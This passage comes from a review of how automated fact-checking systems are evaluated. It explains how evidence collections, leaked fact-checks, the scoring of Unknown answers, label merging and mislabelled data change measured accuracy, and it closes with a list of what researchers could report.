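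Moving from the small collections to the full ones lowered accuracy by 19 points on FEVER, 17 on FEVER 2.0 and 29 on AVeriTeC. The next table shows how many claims the system judged correctly with each.

| Correct verdict | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or False | 57 → 56 of 66 | 44 → 45 of 62 | 59 → 34 of 87 |
| Unknown | 24 → 6 of 34 | 25 → 8 of 31 | 6 → 1 of 7 |
| Conflicting | – | – | 0 → 1 of 6 |
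| All claims | 81 → 62 of 100 | 69 → 53 of 93 | 65 → 36 of 100 |

On the two Wikipedia benchmarks, the system judged true and false claims about as accurately as before, even though the model received complete reference evidence less often (for 54 of the 66 FEVER claims, down from 65). Almost all the loss in accuracy was on claims labelled Unknown.

The small collections had made most of those claims easy. For 39 of the 65, the small collection contained nothing on the subject, and the system got 38 right. For the other 26, it contained sentences chosen for a closely related claim, and the system got only 11 right. With all of Wikipedia available, a search could return pages on the claim's subject, and the system usually answered True or False. This fits the earlier finding that models reject unrelated text more easily than related text that doesn't settle the claim.

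The drop shows that the system agreed less with the labels. Some of those extra True and False verdicts may still have been justified, because the annotators could have missed a relevant page. The researchers did not check this.

The AVeriTeC result is harder to explain because the form of the evidence changed too. The small collections held answers written by annotators, some of which gave the fact-checker's conclusion, while the full collections held the text of web pages. The full collections were also incomplete, with all the cited pages present for only 39 of the 99 claims that had any. On these 39 claims, the number of correct verdicts still fell from 26 to 13, so missing pages cannot be the only cause.

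Always answering False would score 66% on these AVeriTeC claims, more than the system scored with either collection. However, the system did distinguish between the labels, since its balanced accuracy with the small collections was 57.6%, compared with 25% for always answering False.

More searching did not recover the lost accuracy. An agent that chose its own searches used 8 to 11 model calls per claim in the full collections, compared with about one for a single search. It scored 66.0% on FEVER, 51.6% on FEVER 2.0 and 42.0% on AVeriTeC. None of the differences from a single search was statistically clear. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, the agent scored 54.2% and the single search 55.7%.

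### Evidence that makes a verifier worse

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* found a similar gap with Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Replacing retrieved evidence with reference evidence raised their accuracy by 14 to 22 points on AVeriTeC, SciFact, Climate-FEVER and ClimateCheck. In ClimateCheck, systems have to check social media claims about climate change against 394,269 scientific abstracts.

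On ClimateCheck, retrieved abstracts lowered both models' scores. The 8B model's score fell from 52.6% with the claim alone to 28.2% with the abstracts, and the 70B model's fell from 53.9% to 34.5%. On AVeriTeC, retrieved evidence raised the 8B model's score by 22 points and the 70B model's by 7.

The researchers conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck, but their figures give reason to doubt this for ClimateCheck. Scores there were 14 and 15 points higher with reference evidence than with retrieved evidence, which implies scores of about 42% and 50%, still below those without evidence. These estimates are rough because the two comparisons may have used different search methods. The labels can also often be predicted from the claims' wording, since a simple classifier that saw only the claims' words scored 60.2%.

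### Errors with complete evidence

In the study by Pavlíček and colleagues, the cause of most errors seemed to depend on the collection. The next table covers errors on claims with reference evidence.

| What happened to the reference evidence | Small collections | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| In the collection, but not found | 0 | 28 |
| Found, but not passed to the model | 2 | 3 |
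| All of it reached the model | 56 | 20 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| Total errors | 62 | 90 |

A developer who saw only the results for the small collections would try to improve the judging step, because 56 of the 62 errors occurred with complete evidence. One who saw only the results for the full collections would instead try to improve the collection and the search. However, for AVeriTeC's full collections, "all of it" means only that the model received at least one passage from every cited page, and those passages may not have included the one it needed.

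With complete evidence, some of the errors came from the checking program, not the model. The program applied four rules and, with the small collections, changed 24 verdicts to Unknown.

| Rule | Verdicts changed | Correct before | Correct after | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one passage must have the matching stance | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| A claim about what someone said needs proof of who said it and when | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
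| A Conflicting verdict must match the model's labels for the passages | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| The evidence must cover the whole claim | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule about quoted statements reduced accuracy the most, which is why the rules lowered accuracy mainly on AVeriTeC. The program applied it to any claim containing certain words, such as "declared". One false claim was that Milwaukee County had declared its first coronavirus case by a certain date. The model correctly answered False because a passage reported no confirmed cases on that date, but the rule changed the verdict to Unknown. The rule also blocked a verdict on a claim about the share of revenue that "goes to states" in Nigeria, because the program treated "states" as a verb.

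Other losses in accuracy were also avoidable. Five of the changed verdicts, including the one on the Labor Day claim, contradicted the model's own labels for the passages. If the program had used those labels instead, all five would have been correct.

### Ten models with the same evidence

Ten models also received identical passages from the small collections. This test used an earlier prompt and left out the rule about quoted statements. The last two columns show how many of the 215 true or false claims ended as Unknown and how the rules changed the number of correct verdicts.

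| Model | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Ended as Unknown | Effect of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 80.0% | 74.2% | 72.0% | 17 | +4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 83.0% | 78.5% | 68.0% | 37 | −4 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 84.0% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 28 | −3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.0% | 79.6% | 60.0% | 50 | −6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 80.0% | 62.4% | 64.0% | 44 | −7 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 72.0% | 60.2% | 53.0% | 82 | 0 |
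| Phi-4 14B | 80.0% | 64.5% | 56.0% | 60 | +3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 85.0% | 78.5% | 60.0% | 43 | −2 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 81.0% | 72.0% | 54.0% | 75 | −15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 82.0% | 73.1% | 48.0% | 40 | −5 |

A different model scored best on each benchmark. On AVeriTeC, always answering False would score 66%, and only Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.8 27B scored higher. The researchers had used the AVeriTeC claims while developing their system around Qwen3.5 9B, which may have given that model an advantage.

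Of the 476 Unknown verdicts on true or false claims, 391 came from the models rather than the rules. The models often agreed about which claims were hard, and at least seven of the ten ended on Unknown for the same 26 claims. The researchers did not trace the reference evidence in this test, so it is unclear whether the models were too cautious or the passages were insufficient.

The effect of the rules also depended on the model, because a rule that rarely affects one model can overturn many correct answers from another. Muse Glimmer, for example, often answered True while reporting that the evidence did not cover the whole claim, so the coverage rule changed 15 of its verdicts.

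### Different verdicts on identical requests

Small differences between evidence conditions may not come from the evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues ran their basic system twice, with settings meant to make the model's replies repeatable. With the small collections, the model received identical requests both times but changed its verdict on 20 of the 293 claims. Most of the changes cancelled out, so the number of correct verdicts changed by only one on each benchmark.

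With the full collections, the requests were identical for 292 claims, but 32 verdicts changed. Accuracy rose from 62.0% to 66.0% on FEVER and from 36.0% to 38.0% on AVeriTeC, and fell from 57.0% to 51.6% on FEVER 2.0. Some of these changes are as large as the differences between the single search and the agent.

The cause is uncertain. The server stored parts of earlier requests and kept reloading the model, and either could have affected the replies. When the researchers repeated the tests without the reloads, the basic system gave the same replies as in its first run for 292 of the 293 claims. But they did not test the possible causes separately.

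### Fact-checks hidden in the evidence

Evidence can also inflate a score by giving away the answer. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) calls evidence "leaked" if it contains information that existed only after someone had checked the claim. The paper examines MultiFC, whose creators collected evidence by searching Google for claims that fact-checkers had already judged. One false claim was that Google Earth had found an SOS from a woman stranded on a desert island. Its evidence included text from a fact-checking site that called the story a hoax.

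Glockner and colleagues searched for telltale web addresses and phrases and found leaked evidence for 69.7% of the 16,244 false claims. They then read the evidence for 100 of the remaining claims and found leaks for 32.

Models learned to use these leaks. BERT, trained to predict fact-checkers' ratings, was 59% accurate on PolitiFact claims with leaked evidence and 26% accurate on the others. Given only the evidence, without the claim, it still scored 59% and 23%, so it was mostly getting the verdict from the evidence. The two groups of claims had different mixes of labels, which could have explained some of the gap, but a further test on the same claims with and without the leaked text confirmed that the leaks raised accuracy.

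Removing leaked evidence can leave a verifier with nothing that refutes a false claim. For example, one rumour was that making COVID-19 vaccines could kill half a million sharks. Before fact-checkers examined it, there was little reason for anyone to publish a denial. They refuted it by showing that it rested on a false assumption about the vaccines' ingredients. Glockner and colleagues examined 75 false claims and found that fact-checkers had refuted only 20 with evidence that directly contradicted the claim. For many of the others, a verifier without leaked evidence would have good reason to answer Unknown, which counts as wrong if the answer key is based on whether the claim is true.

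*No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) measured how much evidence published after a claim helps Qwen3 14B, a current type of model, judge that claim. Lu and Setiawan removed fact-checking sites from the pages behind AVeriTeC's evidence, then worked out when the remaining pages were published. They asked the model to judge 2,513 true or false claims using either all the remaining evidence or only evidence they could date to before the claim.

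| Claims | Number | Earlier evidence only | All evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence dated before the claim | 1,361 | 74.6% | 83.5% |
| Some evidence dated before the claim | 1,152 | 82.4% | 85.5% |
| All | 2,513 | 78.2% | 84.4% |

Including evidence published after a claim appears to add about 6 points, but filtering it out left more than half of the claims with no evidence, so for them the comparison is between some evidence and none. Among claims that had evidence in both conditions, the gain was 3.1 points. Even this may overstate the benefit of hindsight, because the date filter also removed older pages that the researchers could not date. On QuanTemp++, a set of numerical claims, the filter made almost no difference because few of the pages were published after the claims.

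A date filter doesn't remove what the model learned in training. Without any evidence, Qwen3 14B scored 75.3%, only 3 points less than with the earlier evidence. In a related test, Lu and Setiawan replaced names, places and dates in the claims with placeholders. The share of true claims that the model labelled correctly fell from 42% to 13%, but overall accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8% because the model labelled more of the false claims correctly. The drop on true claims could be partly due to the claims being vaguer. But GPT-2 XL, an older model trained before most of the events, labelled more true claims correctly after the change, which suggests that Qwen had been relying on what it learned in training.

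Researchers have tried several ways to keep verdicts out of the evidence:

- *ClaimCheck* searches only for pages published before the claim. Its comparison with GPT-4o using OpenAI's web search could not apply this limit, so that model may have read later fact-checks.
- *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* uses the fact-check itself as evidence, after GPT-4o-mini has removed every sentence that states or strongly implies the verdict. The rest of the article still comes from a journalist who knew the verdict, so it is probably clearer than what a search would find for a new claim.
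- JSFactCheckBench excludes two fact-checking sites, but other approved sites could still repeat a fact-checker's conclusion.

The problem extends beyond fact-checking. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that search agents can retrieve the answers to benchmark questions from the web. They could do this for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. The paper recommends blocking access to benchmark answers, publishing the agents' searches and keeping some test questions private.

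### Web search and curated summaries

Leaked verdicts also affect the interpretation of one of the largest comparisons of evidence sources. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims from PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation. The models had to choose PolitiFact's rating from six options, ranging from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer that they lacked enough information. The researchers compared four conditions: no evidence, web search, six summaries of PolitiFact articles, and both search and summaries. These are the macro-F1 scores for the models tested in all four conditions. For the GPT models, the results with web search come from OpenAI's separate search versions.

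| Model | No evidence | Web search | Summaries | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 76% | 90% | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23% | 57% | 89% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32% | 27% | 88% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 29% | 25% | 88% | 88% |

DeVerna and colleagues conclude that these models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by how they reason about it. The experiment does not establish this, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the six search results included the article about the tested claim 98% of the time. A model could therefore score well by recognising the matching summary and copying its rating.

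Stanford's summary for general readers, *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, reports the 233% average improvement without mentioning that the summaries given to the models contained the verdicts. The figure is a relative increase in macro-F1, not a gain in percentage points.

The result is still useful for one task, finding an existing fact-check when an old claim resurfaces. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, did poorly even at this task, scoring only 38% with the summaries. When the matching summary was missing, the models seldom gave the correct answer, "not enough information", although such cases were rare.

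The web search scores have a similar problem. GPT-4o's search version linked to PolitiFact's article about the claim in 46% of its responses, so some of its gain probably came from finding the published rating. The Gemini models almost never cited a page, and their scores were slightly lower with search than without. Since most of the claims were old, the test does not show how well these models would check a new claim that PolitiFact had not yet covered.

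## How labels and scoring change measured accuracy

A verifier's score can change even if its verdicts do not, because the test's designer decides how many cases of each kind to include, how much credit an answer of Unknown earns, which labels to treat as different and whose judgement sets the correct label.

### The mix of cases

Overall accuracy is a weighted average. To calculate it, multiply the accuracy on each kind of evidence by the share of claims that come with that kind, then add the results:

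overall accuracy = *w*(supporting) × *a*(supporting) + *w*(conflicting) × *a*(conflicting) + *w*(irrelevant) × *a*(irrelevant),

where *w* is a share and *a* an accuracy. The table applies this to two invented models. The mixes give the shares of supporting, conflicting and irrelevant evidence, in that order.

| | Supporting | Conflicting | Irrelevant | Overall, 60/15/25 mix | Overall, 90/5/5 mix |
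|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 20% | 40% | 70% | 88.5% |
| Model B | 80% | 60% | 80% | 77% | 79% |

Model B leads by 7 points on one mix and trails by 9.5 on the other. Model A scores 15 points higher with supporting evidence and 40 points lower with conflicting or irrelevant evidence, so it leads whenever more than 73% of the claims come with supporting evidence (40/55). A benchmark that supplies the reference evidence for every claim would therefore favour Model A, even if Model B would do better with the results of a poor search.

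CUB is the closest published evaluation to this three-way split. Hagström and colleagues tested 11 models, from GPT-2 XL to GPT-4.1, with helpful, conflicting and irrelevant passages. They reported a score for each kind of passage, but the scores measure how a model used the passage, not whether its answer was correct. They also tested seven techniques for changing how much a model relies on a passage.

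Two of their results on Natural Questions, a question-answering dataset, show how much the mix of passages matters. One is for a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B, and the other is for Qwen2.5 7B with a "multi-agent" method, in which separate calls to the model check whether the passage is relevant and whether the answer is faithful to it. The last three columns are calculated from the published scores, assuming equal numbers of helpful and conflicting passages.

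| System | Helpful and conflicting passages | Irrelevant passages | Overall, 10% irrelevant | Overall, 33% irrelevant | Overall, 50% irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, fine-tuned | 74.2% | 46.3% | 71% | 65% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, multi-agent | 59.1% | 73.3% | 61% | 64% | 66% |

The lead changes hands when 36% of the passages are irrelevant, just above the benchmark's own share of one third.

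An overall score can also hide a technique's effects. One technique made models follow conflicting passages more often but made irrelevant passages more distracting, and another did the reverse. The techniques' gains on Natural Questions and DRUID were close to zero when averaged over all kinds of passage.

The fact-checking claims from DRUID are split too unevenly among the three kinds of passage to be of much use. Only 0.4% of the 4,302 test cases, about 17, have irrelevant passages. One system scored 100% on these and another 94.1%, a difference of one passage. If an overall score gave each kind of passage equal weight, these 17 cases would determine a third of it.

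### Three ways to score Unknown

A test can count an answer of Unknown as an error, leave it out of the total or give it partial credit. Suppose an answer key labels each of 100 claims by whether it is actually true or false. If a verifier answered true or false on every claim, it would be right on 48 of the 50 easiest (96%), 24 of the next 30 (80%) and 10 of the hardest 20 (50%). It could also answer Unknown on the harder claims.

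*Coverage* is the share of claims on which the verifier answers True or False. *Selective error* is the share of those answers that are wrong.

| Claims answered True or False | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Selective error | Score if Unknown is an error | Score if Unknown is left out | Score if Unknown earns 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 82 | 18 | 100% | 18% | 82% | 82% | 82% |
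| Easiest 80 | 72 | 8 | 80% | 10% | 72% | 90% | 87% |
| Easiest 50 | 48 | 2 | 50% | 4% | 48% | 96% | 85.5% |

A different verifier scores highest under each scoring rule. If Unknown counts as an error, guessing on the hardest 20 claims adds ten right answers and cannot lower the score. If Unknown answers are left out, answering another claim raises the expected score only if that answer is more likely to be right than the verifier's average answer. A verifier could then score 100% by answering one easy claim, so this score means little without the share of claims answered. If Unknown earns 0.75 points, a guess raises the expected score only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

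The same trade-off explains why Qwen3.5 27B scored below the 9B model in the comparison by Pavlíček and colleagues. The 27B model had a lower selective error (19% against 25%) but also lower coverage (49% against 68%).

Measured accuracy also depends on how technical failures are scored. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* tested a search method that planned up to four linked questions for each claim. It failed on 27 of 93 claims from FEVER 2.0, for example by returning an invalid reply. The researchers counted failures as errors, so the method scored 51.6%, against 74.2% for a single search. Leaving out each method's failures raises the scores to 73% and 77%. The smaller gap is not necessarily fairer, because the multi-question method may have failed mostly on hard claims.

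### The incentive to guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that ordinary grading teaches models to guess. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, an answer's expected score is the probability that it is right, so even an answer with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". Adding a search tool does not remove the incentive, because guessing still has the higher expected score when the search fails to settle the question.

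Their remedy is to state a confidence target *t* in the prompt and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of an answer is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The 2025 paper gives 2 points for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.) A penalty of 3 points ranks verifiers in the same order as 0.75 points of credit for Unknown. In the invented example, the three strategies would score 28, 48 and 42 points.

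Under a truth-based key, Unknown is never the right verdict for a true or false claim, so guessing True or False never scores worse than answering Unknown. Under an evidence-based key, Unknown can be right, so guessing can lose points. But a verifier still maximizes its expected accuracy by choosing the most likely label, however uncertain that label is. If it gives True a 40% chance of being the correct label, Unknown 35% and False 25%, its best answer is True, even though by its own estimate that answer has a 60% chance of being wrong. Xu suggests this kind of incentive may explain why models underuse Unknown and Conflicting, but does not test the idea.

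In a later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave four models 4,326 short factual questions without any evidence. They scored the same answers with and without a 1-point penalty for errors. The shares of wrong and missing answers in the table are calculated from those two scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong | Share of answers that were right |
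|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 43 | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 5 | 53% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 2 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 7 | 55% |

Claude Opus 4.5 ranks last on accuracy but second when the scoring deducts a point for each error. The researchers used default settings and did not intend a controlled comparison of the models, so the change in rank shows the effect of the scoring rules.

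They also tried to reduce errors with a simple method: having a model answer twice and abstain if its answers were inconsistent. This lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it, but it raised all four penalised scores. Grok 4's accuracy fell from 49% to 36%, while its penalised score rose from 2 to 21.

Stating the scoring rule in the prompt has limits, some of which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. People rarely give a chatbot a confidence target, so a test without one is closer to ordinary use. Even when the prompt stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four models answered too often and scored below the zero they would have received for never answering.

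Later work has tried to train models to respond to such targets. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) argues that training with one fixed penalty teaches a model a single level of risk tolerance, which it cannot adapt to different users. An earlier method put the target in the prompt, but this failed to make models behave differently for different targets. A model also needs to estimate well how likely it is to be right. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that stated confidence had little relation to accuracy in most of the models it compared, except OpenAI's, and that training improved this relation.

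### Scores for each verdict in the AVeriTeC contest

A total score can also hide complete failure on a rare label. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a contest on 1,000 new claims. Teams could use only open-weights models that ran on a single graphics processor, and had an average of one minute per claim. The table shows the scores by correct label.

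| System | Supported (222 claims) | Refuted (719) | Not enough evidence (42) | Conflicting (17) | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTU AIC | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.332 |
| HUMANE | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.271 |
| Yellow Flash | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.253 |
| FZIGOT | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.244 |
| EFC | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.205 |
| Checkmate | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.204 |
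| OldJoe | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.152 |

No system scored above 0.1 on either of the two rarest labels, and four scored zero on both. A score of 0.06 on the Conflicting claims corresponds to one claim out of 17. Some systems never used these two labels, which had little effect on their overall scores because only 59 of the 1,000 claims had them.

CTU AIC won the contest despite having the lowest score on supported claims. Refuted claims contributed about 0.29 of its total of 0.33. On a test with only supported and refuted claims, in equal numbers, HUMANE would lead by 0.31 to 0.29. That estimate is rough because HUMANE's scores by label, weighted by the number of claims with each label, come to 0.31 instead of its published total of 0.27. CTU AIC's scores match its total.

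These scores are also low because a correct verdict counted only if a language model judged that the system's evidence covered more than half of the facts in the reference evidence. Good evidence from other sources could fail that test. When people reviewed a sample of the evidence, they rated 79% of it as mostly or very relevant to the claim, but 41% as covering little or none of the reference evidence. A system that scored zero on Conflicting claims may therefore still have given the right verdict on some of them.

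The winner of the previous contest scored 63%, according to *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024). The fall to 33% does not show that systems got worse, because the organisers changed the claims, the evidence scoring and the limits on computing power.

### Merging labels

The reviewers in the 2025 contest also gave their own verdicts based on the retrieved evidence, so their verdicts can be compared with the systems' under different sets of labels. The calculations below use counts reconstructed from the published percentages. These counts add up to 206, more than the 198 reviews that Akhtar and colleagues report.

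| Labels | Matching verdicts | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, False, Unknown, Conflicting | 129 of 206 (63%) | 47% | 46% |
| True, False, Unknown (including Conflicting) | 132 of 206 (64%) | 61% | 58% |
| True, not True | 168 of 206 (82%) | 81% | 78% |

Merging Conflicting into Unknown adds only three matches, because the systems had answered True or False on 15 of the 17 cases that reviewers called Conflicting. Balanced accuracy still rises by 14 points. With four labels, the systems' 6% recall on Conflicting has a quarter of the weight in the average, but merging puts those 17 cases in a larger class. The two-label version also doesn't count any confusion between False and Unknown as an error.

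Merging Conflicting into Unknown is sometimes necessary. FEVER has no Conflicting label, so *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* converts that answer to Unknown on FEVER claims. But readers can't tell from the merged label whether to look for more evidence or weigh two sides. Models can often distinguish insufficient evidence from conflicting evidence. In Xu's main test, the panel answered Unknown on 69% of claims with insufficient evidence and Conflicting on 77% of those with conflicting evidence.

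Other tests have no Unknown label. The 2025 edition of CheckThat!, a series of fact-checking contests, included a task on numerical claims with the labels True, False and Conflicting. *ClaimIQ at CheckThat! 2025* (Anik, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) describes Conflicting as the label for evidence that is ambiguous, partly supportive or contradictory. The definitions don't cover a claim whose retrieved documents are all irrelevant.

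The same label can therefore mean different things in different tests. Under the prompt used by Pavlíček and colleagues, the label is Conflicting only when some passages establish the claim, others contradict the same assertion, and no correction, later date or other information resolves the disagreement. Partial evidence is labeled Unknown. For example, if the claim is that the Harrow Bridge opened in 1932 and carried trams, and the evidence confirms only the year, the correct label would be Conflicting in CheckThat! but Unknown under that prompt.

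Even with fixed labels, models with similar average scores can have different strengths. Anik and colleagues trained three versions of Llama 3.1 8B for the contest, each on a different selection of evidence. The table compares two of them, one given the three sentences that best matched the claim's words and the other given a full document.

| Evidence | F1, True | F1, False | F1, Conflicting | Macro-F1 |
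|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three sentences | 42% | 76% | 11% | 43% |
| Full document | 23% | 73% | 32% | 42% |

The version that read the full document recognised Conflicting claims much better and true ones much worse. Its macro-F1 had been 94.5% on the validation claims, which came from the same data as its training claims. Anik and colleagues suggest that it had learned patterns specific to that data, or that the evidence and writing style in the test differed.

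### Wrong and disputed labels

A score also depends on the people who decided the correct answers. AVeriTeC's kappa of 0.619 gives a rough idea of how often its annotators disagreed. Kappa is (*o* − *e*)/(1 − *e*), where *o* is the share of claims on which annotators agreed and *e* is the share on which they would agree by chance. If chance agreement is 25%, as it would be with four equally likely labels, the annotators disagreed on about 29% of claims. If it is 44%, as it would be with the label frequencies in AVeriTeC's development set, they disagreed on about 21%.

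The 2025 contest kept AVeriTeC's rule of dropping claims that annotators still disagreed about after a second round. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes some of the claims that would be hardest to verify in ordinary use.

More annotation may not settle the remaining disagreements. Xu cites research in which people still disagreed about what a text implies even when researchers collected more ratings and varied the context. One alternative is to score a verdict by the share of annotators who chose it. If six of ten annotators choose Unknown and four choose False, a verifier that answers False would earn 0.4 points instead of none.

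Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, measured how much bad labels affect comparisons between models. They took 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, each a statement paired with a document that either supports it or does not. They looked for bad labels as follows:

1. Four language models judged every example. At least one of them disagreed with the label on about 40% of the examples.
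2. Three language-model judges checked the reasoning behind the disputed verdicts. The 344 examples that passed all three checks went to human reviewers.
3. Two of the paper's authors reviewed each example. They agreed on only 52.4% in the first round, then went back over many of the disagreements.

They found that 117 labels were wrong (6.7% of all examples) and 159 examples were ambiguous (9.1%). Most of the ambiguity came from missing context or vague wording. In one case, the answer depended on knowing that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United.

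Seo and colleagues then corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous examples and compared macro-F1 before and after. These are the top five of nine models, all since replaced by newer ones, with ranks in brackets.

| Model | Original labels | After corrections | Ambiguous examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0% (1) | 86.0% (1) | 26.7% |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4% (2) | 81.2% (5) | 30.9% |
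| o1 | 72.7% (3) | 85.4% (2) | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 version of Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8% (4) | 82.9% (3) | 8.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 version of Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7% (5) | 81.7% (4) | 11.1% |

MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically for this task, dropped from second place to fifth. It had agreed with the original labels on ambiguous examples more often than the other models, which may mean it followed the datasets' conventions for labelling unclear cases.

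However, the corrections may favour large general-purpose models. Reviewers saw an example only if one of the four screening models had disputed its label, so they could not find wrong labels that all four accepted. This selection also helps explain the very low scores on the ambiguous examples. Seo and colleagues left the four screening models out of the ranking, but o1 comes from the same company as two of them and may make similar judgements. The new ranking is probably more accurate, but reviewing a random sample of all the labels could test that.

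Annotators may also have had different information than the models did. *Verify with Caution* (2025), a study of automatic measures of factual accuracy, identifies this as a major source of apparent model errors.

### What to report

Readers can work out most of these effects for themselves if researchers publish enough detail.

| What researchers publish | What readers can work out |
|---|---|
| The number of claims and the accuracy for each kind of evidence | Overall accuracy for any other mix of evidence |
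| How often the verifier gave each verdict, for each correct label | Accuracy, balanced accuracy, macro-F1, the score for always giving the same answer and the effect of merging labels |
| The numbers of right, wrong and Unknown verdicts and of technical failures | Coverage, selective error and the score under any penalty or partial credit |
| The full prompt and the scoring rule | Whether the model knew what a wrong answer would cost |
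| A truth-based and an evidence-based label for each claim | The score on either answer key |
| A definition of each label that covers partial and missing evidence | Whether the same label means the same thing in two tests |
| Accuracy with and without a requirement for correct evidence | How much of a low score comes from the evidence |
| Each annotator's label for each claim | Agreement on each label, and the score on undisputed claims |
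| Every verdict from repeated runs | How much the score varies by chance, and the new score if someone corrects a label |
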